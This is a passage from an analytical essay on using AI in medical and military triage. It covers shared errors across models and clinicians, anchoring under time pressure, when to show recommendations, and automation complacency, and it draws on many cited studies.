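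Fairness is a strong reason for uniformity. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, recalls the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey, who treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. A common rule makes favouritism harder, but its errors can still fall mostly on certain people. Basu points out that in the Kaiser Permanente hospitals, which all used the ESI, undertriage was 37% more frequent among patients who had recently been in intensive care. A program that reacts to a word about race would be unfair in the same way in every hospital that used it. However, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm makes all the decisions.

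Uniformity can also be necessary for coordination, as when two aircraft on a collision course must not both climb.

Missing information is a reason not to apply an automated system uniformly, but it isn't always decisive. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts about a patient, to decide whether someone with bleeding in the stomach or bowel needs to stay in hospital. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) and a follow-up covering 3,617 patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), tested whether emergency physicians add anything to the score. The researchers grouped patients who could not be told apart by those nine facts and found evidence that physicians could still tell some high-risk patients from low-risk ones, using information the score leaves out. Yet the score alone was about as good as the physicians' decisions, and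 arguably better. Requiring all physicians to follow it might have improved decisions on average while discarding some of what they knew about individual patients.

Decision makers who use similar methods can fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, cite lenders whose methods of assessing credit had grown alike and then failed together when the economy changed. A new epidemic could similarly cause triage programs trained on earlier patients to fail together.

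Uniform decisions can be harmful against an opponent, who changes the conditions on purpose. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads and the enemy has enough troops to ambush one. If a program always recommends the same road in the same circumstances, an enemy who has worked out the pattern can ambush the convoy every time. If the program instead chose at random between two equally good roads, with equal odds, the enemy would guess right only half the time. Commanders need not act erratically to achieve this, and people's habits are often predictable anyway.

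### When a hundred hospitals make the same mistake

Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with the same rare presentation, and each has a 5% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, about five hospitals will miss it. Now suppose that all 100 follow a single program, which has a 5% chance of being wrong about this presentation. (A fixed program either handles it correctly or doesn't, so the 5% describes what the hospitals know before anyone has tested it.) The average is still five, but the possible outcomes are very different:

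| | Independent errors | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that miss it | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none do | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 do | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 do | practically zero | 5% |

Most of the time, the shared program gives the better result, because no patient at any hospital comes to harm. Whether the hospitals should accept the 5% risk of a complete failure depends on how harm adds up. If each missed patient suffers separately and nobody else is affected, the expected harm is the same in both columns.

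If the illness is infectious, missing 100 patients could do far more than 20 times the harm of missing five, because each can infect others while no hospital raises the alarm. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number missed. The average of that square is about 30 with independent errors and 500 with the shared program, so the shared program's expected harm is nearly 17 times as great. If one correct diagnosis is enough to warn everyone, at least one of the 100 independent hospitals is also practically certain to make it, compared with a 95% chance for the shared program.

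This comparison exaggerates the difference, because doctors' errors are not independent. Doctors learn from similar textbooks, and some patients are difficult for everyone. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five AI systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who answered was also wrong. Replacing the physicians with a single system would therefore have lost little protection on those seven cases.

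### Losing the second check

Many hospitals rely on a second reader, human or machine, to catch what the first misses. If each reader misses 5% of emergencies and their errors are independent, the two would both miss the same 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of emergencies, or 25 in every 10,000.

Now suppose the second reader copies the first one's answer four times out of five and judges independently the rest of the time. The first reader still misses 5% of emergencies. The second repeats four-fifths of those errors, which is 4% of all emergencies. The second reader judges the remaining 1% independently and misses one in twenty of them, which adds 0.05%. Both readers therefore miss 4.05% of emergencies, about 16 times as many as if they had judged independently. The second reader's own error rate is still 5%, so a hospital that checked only each reader's accuracy would not detect the increase in shared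 errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the readers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.8, the probability that both readers miss is 0.0025 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.0405, as before. This probability can never exceed the error rate of the more accurate reader, so a hospital can reduce shared misses by making the readers more accurate or more independent.

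A hospital can measure how often its clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that clinicians and the model first judge the same cases separately, and that evaluators then sort the results into four groups. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, both in 15 and neither in 845. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, which is about half the 15 in the example.

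Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its errors overlap with the clinician's by more than a set limit, such as 1.2 times the overlap expected if their errors were independent. That seems too strict for an audit at one hospital. By their calculation, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000, because shared errors are too rare to estimate their rate precisely. The limit would also rule out a useful model in their own example, where the clinician makes 95 errors and the model gets 80 of those cases right. Their separate, tighter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm makes more sense, although those cases are even rarer.

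The overlap can also change once the clinician and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model that answered after the clinician repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of a sample of 58 cases. When the model answered first, it included the clinician's whole list in only 3%. An audit that compared their separate judgements would have made the model look like a much better check on the clinician than it was when it answered second.

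### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using one company's model to check another's may not protect a hospital from shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Hospitals that all buy the best available models may therefore have similar errors even if they use different suppliers.

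The 33% is a low threshold, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might choose the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The people answered different questions, so the gap is only approximate.

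Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because the vote is wrong when most models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

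None of these studies tested triage. The seven models in Thessaloniki often gave different triage ratings, but they may still share errors, because two models can disagree about many patients and still make the same mistake on a patient with a rare illness.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used 15 open models and five sets of true and false statements, with two methods of reading from a model's internal activity whether it classed a statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method. Yet the share of false statements that both models classed as true hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Accuracy varied much more between pairs, so a hospital that chose its second model because it came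 from a different family could easily lose more through poorer accuracy than it gained.

They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges two statements that can't both be true, such as "patient A is more urgent than patient B" and the reverse. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the check can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one. In their illustration, two models share 10 errors and the check reveals six. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would pass the check more often, but wouldn't necessarily be right more often.

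Pairing a model with a person may work better than pairing it with a second model. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than different LLMs' errors differed from one another. This advantage lasts only while the person keeps judging independently.

### Many decision makers using one algorithm

In the example of the 100 hospitals, each hospital has its own patient, and the shared program leaves the average number of errors unchanged. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the average can get worse when decision makers choose from the same pool. They modelled two firms that hire one person each, in random order, with each firm using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that both firms would rationally prefer to their own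 evaluators but that leaves them with worse employees overall.

A hypothetical rescue shows how this can happen. Two helicopters arrive one after the other at an accident with three casualties, and each can take one. Immediate evacuation would be worth 3 points to the first casualty, 2 to the second and 1 to the third, so the best possible total is 5. Each crew has a medic who ranks the casualties correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. A program ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise also puts them in random order.

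The average total is 4.54 if each crew follows its own medic and 4.53 if both follow the program. When the program's ranking is wrong, both crews work from the same wrong list, whereas a second medic may notice the person the first one overlooked. A crew that wanted only the best result for its own helicopter would still choose the program, whatever the other crew did.

The loss here is tiny, and using the program in both helicopters would give the better total if it were right 55% of the time. The theorem shows only that a slightly better algorithm can do harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a different model of a hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

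Raghavan is also sceptical of some of the stronger objections to shared algorithms, such as the claim that a person the algorithm rejects has nowhere else to go. He and Hedden reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. The same would be true of a region with ten free intensive care beds. Ten patients will get them either way, so what matters is whether the beds go to those who need them most.

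The reply doesn't work for decisions that depend on a fixed threshold, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. For example, if a telephone advice service wrongly tells a caller with a dangerous headache to stay at home, the caller may ring another service, which has no limit on how many callers it can send to hospital. If both services use the same program, the caller gets the same wrong answer twice. A shared program therefore does more damage where people depend on second opinions than where they compete for a fixed number of places.

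Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of independent information a more convincing objection. They note that one system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well as those algorithms would separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical. The Colombian result suggests that a simple majority vote among LLMs won't be enough.

### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested how giving people the same advice affects their agreement with one another. They showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, each for 30 seconds. Participants diagnosed each as a healthy ear, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with diagnostic probabilities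 that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made these up to favour the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on all 21 photographs | 64% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the 18 with correct advice | 67% | 83% |
| Accuracy on the 3 with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |
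| Accuracy on those 3, most experienced doctors | 56% | 36% |

On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants had given 322 correct answers without it, and they changed 174 of these (54%) to wrong ones. A manager who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and see a clear success. Participants' average confidence on these photographs stayed at 3.2 out of 6, so it did not reveal that more of their answers were now wrong. Hedman and colleagues report that the accuracy of the most experienced doctors fell by 20 percentage points, yet they write that this group was not misled.

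Nobody saw the photographs twice without advice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The three photographs were also harder than the rest from the start, and a different three might have produced a different result. Even so, repetition alone can't easily explain why accuracy rose where the advice was right and fell where it was wrong.

The gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice were both 16 percentage points per photograph. Because 18 pieces of advice were correct and three were wrong, an error caused by wrong advice would have to be about six times as harmful as one prevented by correct advice to cancel the benefit. That is unlikely for ear infections but quite possible in triage, if the program is right about common complaints and wrong about a rare emergency.

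### Hotline staff who caught wrong scores

People do sometimes resist wrong advice. The child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Staff decide which calls the county should investigate. Missing a child at risk can be fatal, and an unnecessary investigation burdens a family.

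Since August 2016, a program has shown the staff a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the program wrong information, often by recording zero for things that had happened. Some of the scores were therefore wrong, though usually not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases, which would have been unethical to set up as an experiment.

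Staff chose to investigate almost 60% of cases whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. The investigations suggest that staff were right to distinguish between them. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

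Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. At lower scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. Staff did take the program into account, however. They investigated 58% of the cases that were truly above the threshold before the program arrived, and 71% afterwards.

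De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which contained the correct information even when the program didn't. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The study can't test either explanation, and people who join the hotline later may not develop the same skill.

The comparison with the eardrum study supports the first explanation. The doctors had only a photograph and half a minute, so they had no separate evidence to challenge the AI with. The hotline staff had information that the fault hadn't affected. A triage nurse is somewhere in between, because the nurse can see and question the patient but has only a few minutes.

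### Whose judgement a system should copy

Advice about a heart attack or an ear infection can be compared with a right answer, but some urgent decisions have no right answer because people disagree about the goal. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of rapid triage decisions, some physicians wanted to do the greatest good with available resources, while others also gave priority to patients in most urgent need. These goals conflict when the most urgent patient is also the least likely to survive.

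The US military's research agency, DARPA, set up its In the Moment programme for decisions of this kind. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a method borrowed from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range that experts draw. The programme similarly aimed to measure how trusted people decide and then check where an algorithm's choices fall among theirs. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, rejected "one-size-fits-all risk values" because a commander's intentions change from one situation to the next.

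In McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the evaluation team describes four attributes on which medics differ:

- how much weight they give to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened
- how far they favour their own unit
- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they stay with their present patients or search for more.

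*ALIGN* (2025) describes a system that can match such attributes, and an invented case in the paper shows why the choice of attributes matters. A medic has to decide whom to treat, and the person with the more serious injuries is a thief. The unadjusted model chose the thief because of the injuries, but a medic who gives weight to moral responsibility might choose differently.

The researchers measured each medic's attributes with test scenarios and adjusted an AI to match those attributes. They asked 64 people, most of them combat medics, which decision maker they would hand decisions to. In 85% of forced choices, participants picked the matched AI over the unadjusted one. The link between matching and trust was weaker. The correlation was about 0.22, so matching accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran a similar trial in October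 2025. According to its article *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI.

These results measure willingness to delegate, which is how *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust. They don't show that the matched AI treats patients better, because people may prefer a colleague who shares their priorities even when those priorities are bad.

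Matching each AI to a medic also preserves the inconsistency between medics. Suppose 60 of 100 medics would treat a badly wounded attacker before a less badly wounded victim, and 40 would do the opposite. If each medic has a matched AI, the order of treatment still depends on who is on duty, so the software reproduces the pattern noise exactly. If every AI follows the majority, the same rule applies to all patients, but the views of the other 40 medics have no effect, and if the majority is wrong, every AI makes the same mistake. An AI that chose at random in a 60 to 40 ratio would stay within the range of expert opinion, but chance would decide each patient's place in the queue.

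Kitware, which built software for the programme, argues in *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) that a system which pursues a single measure, such as survival, can't capture everything that matters in triage. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the system should copy whoever is using it. The four attributes call for different treatment. If an army accepts Larrey's rule, a preference for one's own unit is a bias that software should remove. There is a better case for letting medics differ on whether to search for more casualties, which depends largely on what they can see on the ground, and on how much to weigh their own safety, because they bear that risk personally. The army as a whole should decide how much a patient's guilt counts, and it can do so openly before anyone is wounded.

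## Choosing what to show operators, and when, under time pressure

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could set aside a wrong score because they had other evidence and some time to consult it. With less time, more depends on how the program presents its output. Designers have to choose whether to show a summary of the facts, an estimate of risk or a recommended action, and whether to show it before or after the person makes a first judgement.

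### What each kind of output leaves to the person

For the woman with chest pain, a summary might read "chest pain, nausea, pulse 104, no electrocardiogram yet". A risk estimate might put her chance of needing intensive care at 4%, and a recommendation might be "level 2".

With the summary, the nurse has to interpret the facts. With the risk estimate, the nurse still has to decide how much risk justifies level 2. If one nurse moves patients up at 3% and another at 5%, they will rate the woman differently even though both accept the 4% estimate. A risk estimate can therefore reduce pattern noise but does little to reduce level noise. A recommendation has the threshold built in, so it can reduce both, but any error in the threshold affects everyone who follows it.

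Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what they would want from software that advises on blood transfusions for injured patients. Seventeen wanted treatment recommendations, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need the treatment, and 15 wanted the patient information it was based on. Only three wanted figures on the model's performance, although these would help them decide how far to trust it. In a separate interview, one physician complained that a label such as "medium risk" leaves it unclear whether the treatment is recommended.

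### An experiment with trauma teams' decisions

Mastrianni and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 35 providers (surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians, and a nurse practitioner) from six American hospital systems. Each provider judged 12 simulated patients, based on real children whose need for treatment had been hard to judge. A spoken report described each patient in about a minute and a half, and a countdown gave the provider 30 more seconds after the report ended. For each patient, the researchers analysed the provider's decisions on whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

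Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the facts as they came up in the report and highlighted abnormal or worsening values. In the other six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended.

The researchers simulated the AI. They took the risk estimates from existing statistical models but wrote the recommendations themselves, using what they knew about the real patients. Each provider received 12 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong.

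| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Information and recommendations | 64.4% |
| Information alone | 56.3% |
| Neither | 55.8% |

After adjustment for the difficulty of the decision and other factors, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with neither (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Information alone was not significantly better than neither, and information with recommendations was not significantly better than information alone (p = 0.15). The experiment supports showing both rather than neither, but it doesn't establish that the recommendations made the difference. It also can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk estimate, because the two always appeared together.

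The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the provider had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Providers chose most of their final answers while the report was still playing. Of these early answers, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. Both displays had shown the same kind of information up to then, and a recommendation can't have improved an answer that the provider gave before seeing it.

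After a recommendation appeared, providers changed 16 answers from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong. (The paper's breakdown of wrong answers falls three short of its stated total, so these counts may be slightly off.) There is therefore little sign that recommendations raised the 64% indirectly, by prompting providers to replace wrong early answers and so removing them from the count. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations, although a difference would be expected if the recommendations were causing the result. Some of the advantage may be due to chance.

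Recommendations seem to have influenced undecided providers most. When a correct recommendation appeared before providers had answered, they answered correctly 29 times and apparently incorrectly only three times. But when a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer they had already chosen, they kept the wrong answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times.

Eighteen providers said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician welcomed a conflicting recommendation, even when the AI was wrong, because it forced a pause for thought. A surgeon found the experience "discomfiting", and a junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI with a real patient. Others worried that overriding the AI could cause distrust in the team or count against them in court. A system that some staff follow and others ignore could increase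 the differences between them.

Providers were less wary of the summary, which several regarded as objective. A summary can still mislead by emphasising the wrong fact. The displays also didn't mark information that nobody had collected yet. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest marking it, because a doctor who sees that something is missing might decide to wait.

### Why the first answer sticks

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one considers, whether it is the machine's or one's own. One explanation, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, is that people start from that answer and adjust it using what else they know. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop once they reach a plausible answer, and a deadline can make them stop sooner.

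Suppose two nurses rate the woman with chest pain from 0 to 100. On their own, Nurse G would give her 70 and Nurse H would give her 50, while a program's rating is 40. Given enough time, each nurse would settle halfway between her own rating and the program's, but she can adjust by only one point a second.

| | Nurse G | Nurse H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Program, with plenty of time | 55 | 45 | 10 |
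| Program's rating first, five seconds to adjust | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Own rating first, five seconds to adjust | 65 | 45 | 20 |

When the nurses see the program's rating first and have little time, they agree perfectly, but only because Nurse G can't use most of what she knows. If the right rating is 67, as in the earlier example, both are 22 points too low. When they make their own ratings first under the same deadline, Nurse G's answer stays nearly correct, but the nurses disagree as much as they did originally.

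Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as a distortion of the normal rule for combining evidence:

final odds = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the machine's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, the person gives each source its proper weight. Anchoring on the machine means β is above 1. Suppose a nurse's observations favour level 2 over level 3 by 3 to 1, the program's answer favours level 3 by 2 to 1, and the two levels were equally likely beforehand. The correct odds for level 2 are 3 × ½ = 1.5, so the nurse should choose level 2. If her β is 2, her odds are 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and she chooses level 3.

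### Advice before or after a first judgement

Early experiments on this question used members of the public and simple tasks. Rastogi and colleagues trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, then showed them each student's details with an AI's prediction. For some students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore helped people reject the false predictions, although the trend was only just statistically significant.

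Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, reversed the order by having people answer spatial and counting problems alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. People tended to keep their first answers, but followed the AI more often when they had longer to consider its suggestion. Hou and colleagues conclude from research on time pressure that enough time after AI advice reduces blind adherence to it. That fits the results when advice comes first, but more time can make people follow the AI more if they have already answered.

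*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people AI advice before and after they gave their own answer. In an experiment, 316 people used a list of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, some with timers and some without. The AI advice was sometimes wrong or second-best. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first, and they copied more of the poor advice, but their overall accuracy was similar. Without timers, the order made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or copying.

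In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, participants under time pressure took an average of 39 seconds per alien with advice first and 56 seconds with advice afterwards. At those speeds they could treat about 31 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 21. They copied 56% of poor recommendations with advice first and 42% with advice afterwards. The same people worked both with and without timers. Copying increased under time pressure, but not significantly, perhaps because people who had worked against the timers kept their hurried habits after the timers disappeared. Emergency staff might similarly keep working hurriedly on a quiet night after a busy one.

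People who answer before seeing an automated verdict sometimes still change their answer afterwards. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it for 17.7% of pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for 10 seconds.

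The system helped most with a 2-second viewing time, where it raised accuracy from about 63% to 78%, compared with 68% to 80% at 10 seconds. Even with its help, people were less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, it lowered their accuracy at every viewing time. This harm did not increase significantly under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a good test.

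The time limits in these experiments affected different steps. Rastogi and colleagues limited the time people had to adjust the machine's answer, so people stayed closer to it. Cao and colleagues limited the time for considering advice, so people stayed closer to their own answers. Hua and colleagues limited the time for looking at the evidence, which made people's first answers weaker. Those who said they were guessing switched to wrong advice 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who felt certain. So asking a triage nurse to answer before seeing the machine's advice will protect her judgement only if she has had time to form one.

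### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested whether experts also rely more on a machine when they are rushed. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI on the screen. In both sessions, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

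The researchers measured reliance by how much of the distance to the AI's estimate an expert had covered:

reliance = change from first estimate ÷ (change from first estimate + remaining distance to the AI's estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then answers 30%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Reliance is 0 if the expert doesn't move and 1 if the expert adopts the AI's estimate. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the example above, these averages would give final answers of about 29.6% and 30.8%.

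The measure ignores direction, so an expert who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's estimate, would still score 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. It also counts occasion noise as reliance, because some experts would have given a different estimate two weeks later even without the AI. If time pressure makes judgements less consistent, as Rothstein found in the laboratory, some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may be occasion noise. A repeat session without the AI would have shown how much of the rise was noise.

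The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But as with the error formula, a lower average error did not guarantee better decisions at a threshold. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the right side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of 560 judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of 25%, which corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right answers wrong.

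The countdown did not make these harmful reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. The estimates in them were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a nurse's confidence in an assisted answer is a poor sign that she has checked it.

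### A second reader for chest X-rays

A machine can also act as the second reader, after the person has judged. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested this in an online survey of 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments. Pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can quickly become fatal, and a small one may show on an X-ray only as a faint line. Each physician judged 20 X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan.

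For the five subtle cases, the physicians recognised the pneumothorax 54.8% of the time on their own. The researchers counted 85.0% as caught after the physicians saw the AI's output, meaning that the physician had either recognised the pneumothorax at first or now wanted a scan. This comparison overstates the improvement because the first figure leaves out physicians who were unsure and already wanted a scan, while the second includes those who still wanted one. Including them in both figures gives a rise from 70.6% to 85.0%, about 14 percentage points rather than 30.

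The physicians initially saw no pneumothorax in 339 readings of the subtle cases. After the AI marked one, they asked for a scan in 211 of these (62%). This is the best evidence that a second reader can recover missed cases, but Cırıl and colleagues used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly. The same willingness to reconsider could do harm when the AI is wrong. In the eardrum experiment, participants abandoned 54% of their correct answers after wrong advice.

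Across all 20 X-rays, the share of responses in favour of a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The size of this increase is uncertain, because 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other and the survey had no option for physicians the AI had persuaded to order a scan. When the contradictory answers were excluded, the share rose from 11.5% to 16.7%, with no significant rise among patients without a pneumothorax.

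A CT scan makes it safer to use the machine as a second reader, because a physician who disagrees with the machine can get more evidence instead of choosing between two opinions. When there is no time for another test, someone still has to choose. A second reader also gives no warning when it makes the same mistake as the person. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) describes how this agreement, which it calls false confirmation, can strengthen the person's wrong opinion.

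### Explanations that nobody has time to read

An explanation should help people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when an LLM had explained them, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. People's accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive explanations slowed them down considerably.

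Time pressure probably makes this worse. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, which is longer than the whole countdown in the pathology experiment and about a tenth of a 2.4-minute triage. A nurse who can't finish reading learns only that an explanation exists, which may make the program's answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

Some experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people engage with explanations more when a task is difficult enough to make the effort worthwhile. In an emergency, an explanation is most likely to help if checking it is much quicker than working out the answer. The nurse can read "Level 2: chest pain, pulse 104" in about two seconds and compare it with the patient in front of her. "No electrocardiogram yet" is even more useful because it makes the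 next step clear.

However, a short explanation doesn't always stop people from following poor advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people copied much of the poor advice even though it came with a reason a few words long. An explanation can also omit what changed the answer, as with the 1,983 explanations that never mentioned race. During training, when they have time to ask questions, staff can instead learn how accurate a system is and what mistakes it typically makes.

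### Matching the display to the time available

When operators have only seconds to decide, they are likely to accept the first answer they see on the screen. A hospital or command should therefore show a recommendation first only if, in tests under the real time limit, the system's recommendations were more accurate than the staff's own decisions on that kind of case. Otherwise, it is safer to show staff a few highlighted facts.

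If the nurse has a few minutes, she can record her own rating before she sees the program's. The program then needs to interrupt her only when the two ratings differ. If they differ for 20% of patients and she takes 30 seconds to consider each disagreement, this adds an average of 6 seconds per patient. Those 30 seconds need to be set aside for her, because otherwise she may keep her first answer without reconsidering it.

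The AI's confidence could help decide which cases get more time. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. When people could also see the AI's confidence, this allocation helped them reject incorrect low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. The allocation also leaves people the least time to catch high-confidence errors.

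The following choices are a starting point for local tests. The experiments were too short to show whether staff would keep checking a program's advice after months of it being mostly correct.

| Time to decide | What to show | When to show it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | One recommended action and one or two facts that the person can check at a glance; only the facts if the program is not clearly more accurate | Immediately | People adopt a wrong recommendation |
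| Minutes | Key facts, abnormal values and missing information, followed by a recommendation with a brief reason | The facts as they arrive; the recommendation after the person records a first judgement | People keep a wrong first judgement, or abandon a correct one that they had no time to form |
| Longer | A full summary, a risk estimate, a recommendation and an explanation | After an independent judgement, with time for another test or a second opinion if the two differ | The person and the program make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation |

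## Finding and limiting automation complacency

A nurse who checks every recommendation in a new program's first week may check hardly any six months later if the program has almost always been right. This complacency builds up over many cases, whereas a deadline can make people rely on a program within a single case. Complacency is also hard to detect because, until the program fails, a nurse who has stopped checking gets much the same results as one who still checks.

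### Why people stop watching a reliable machine

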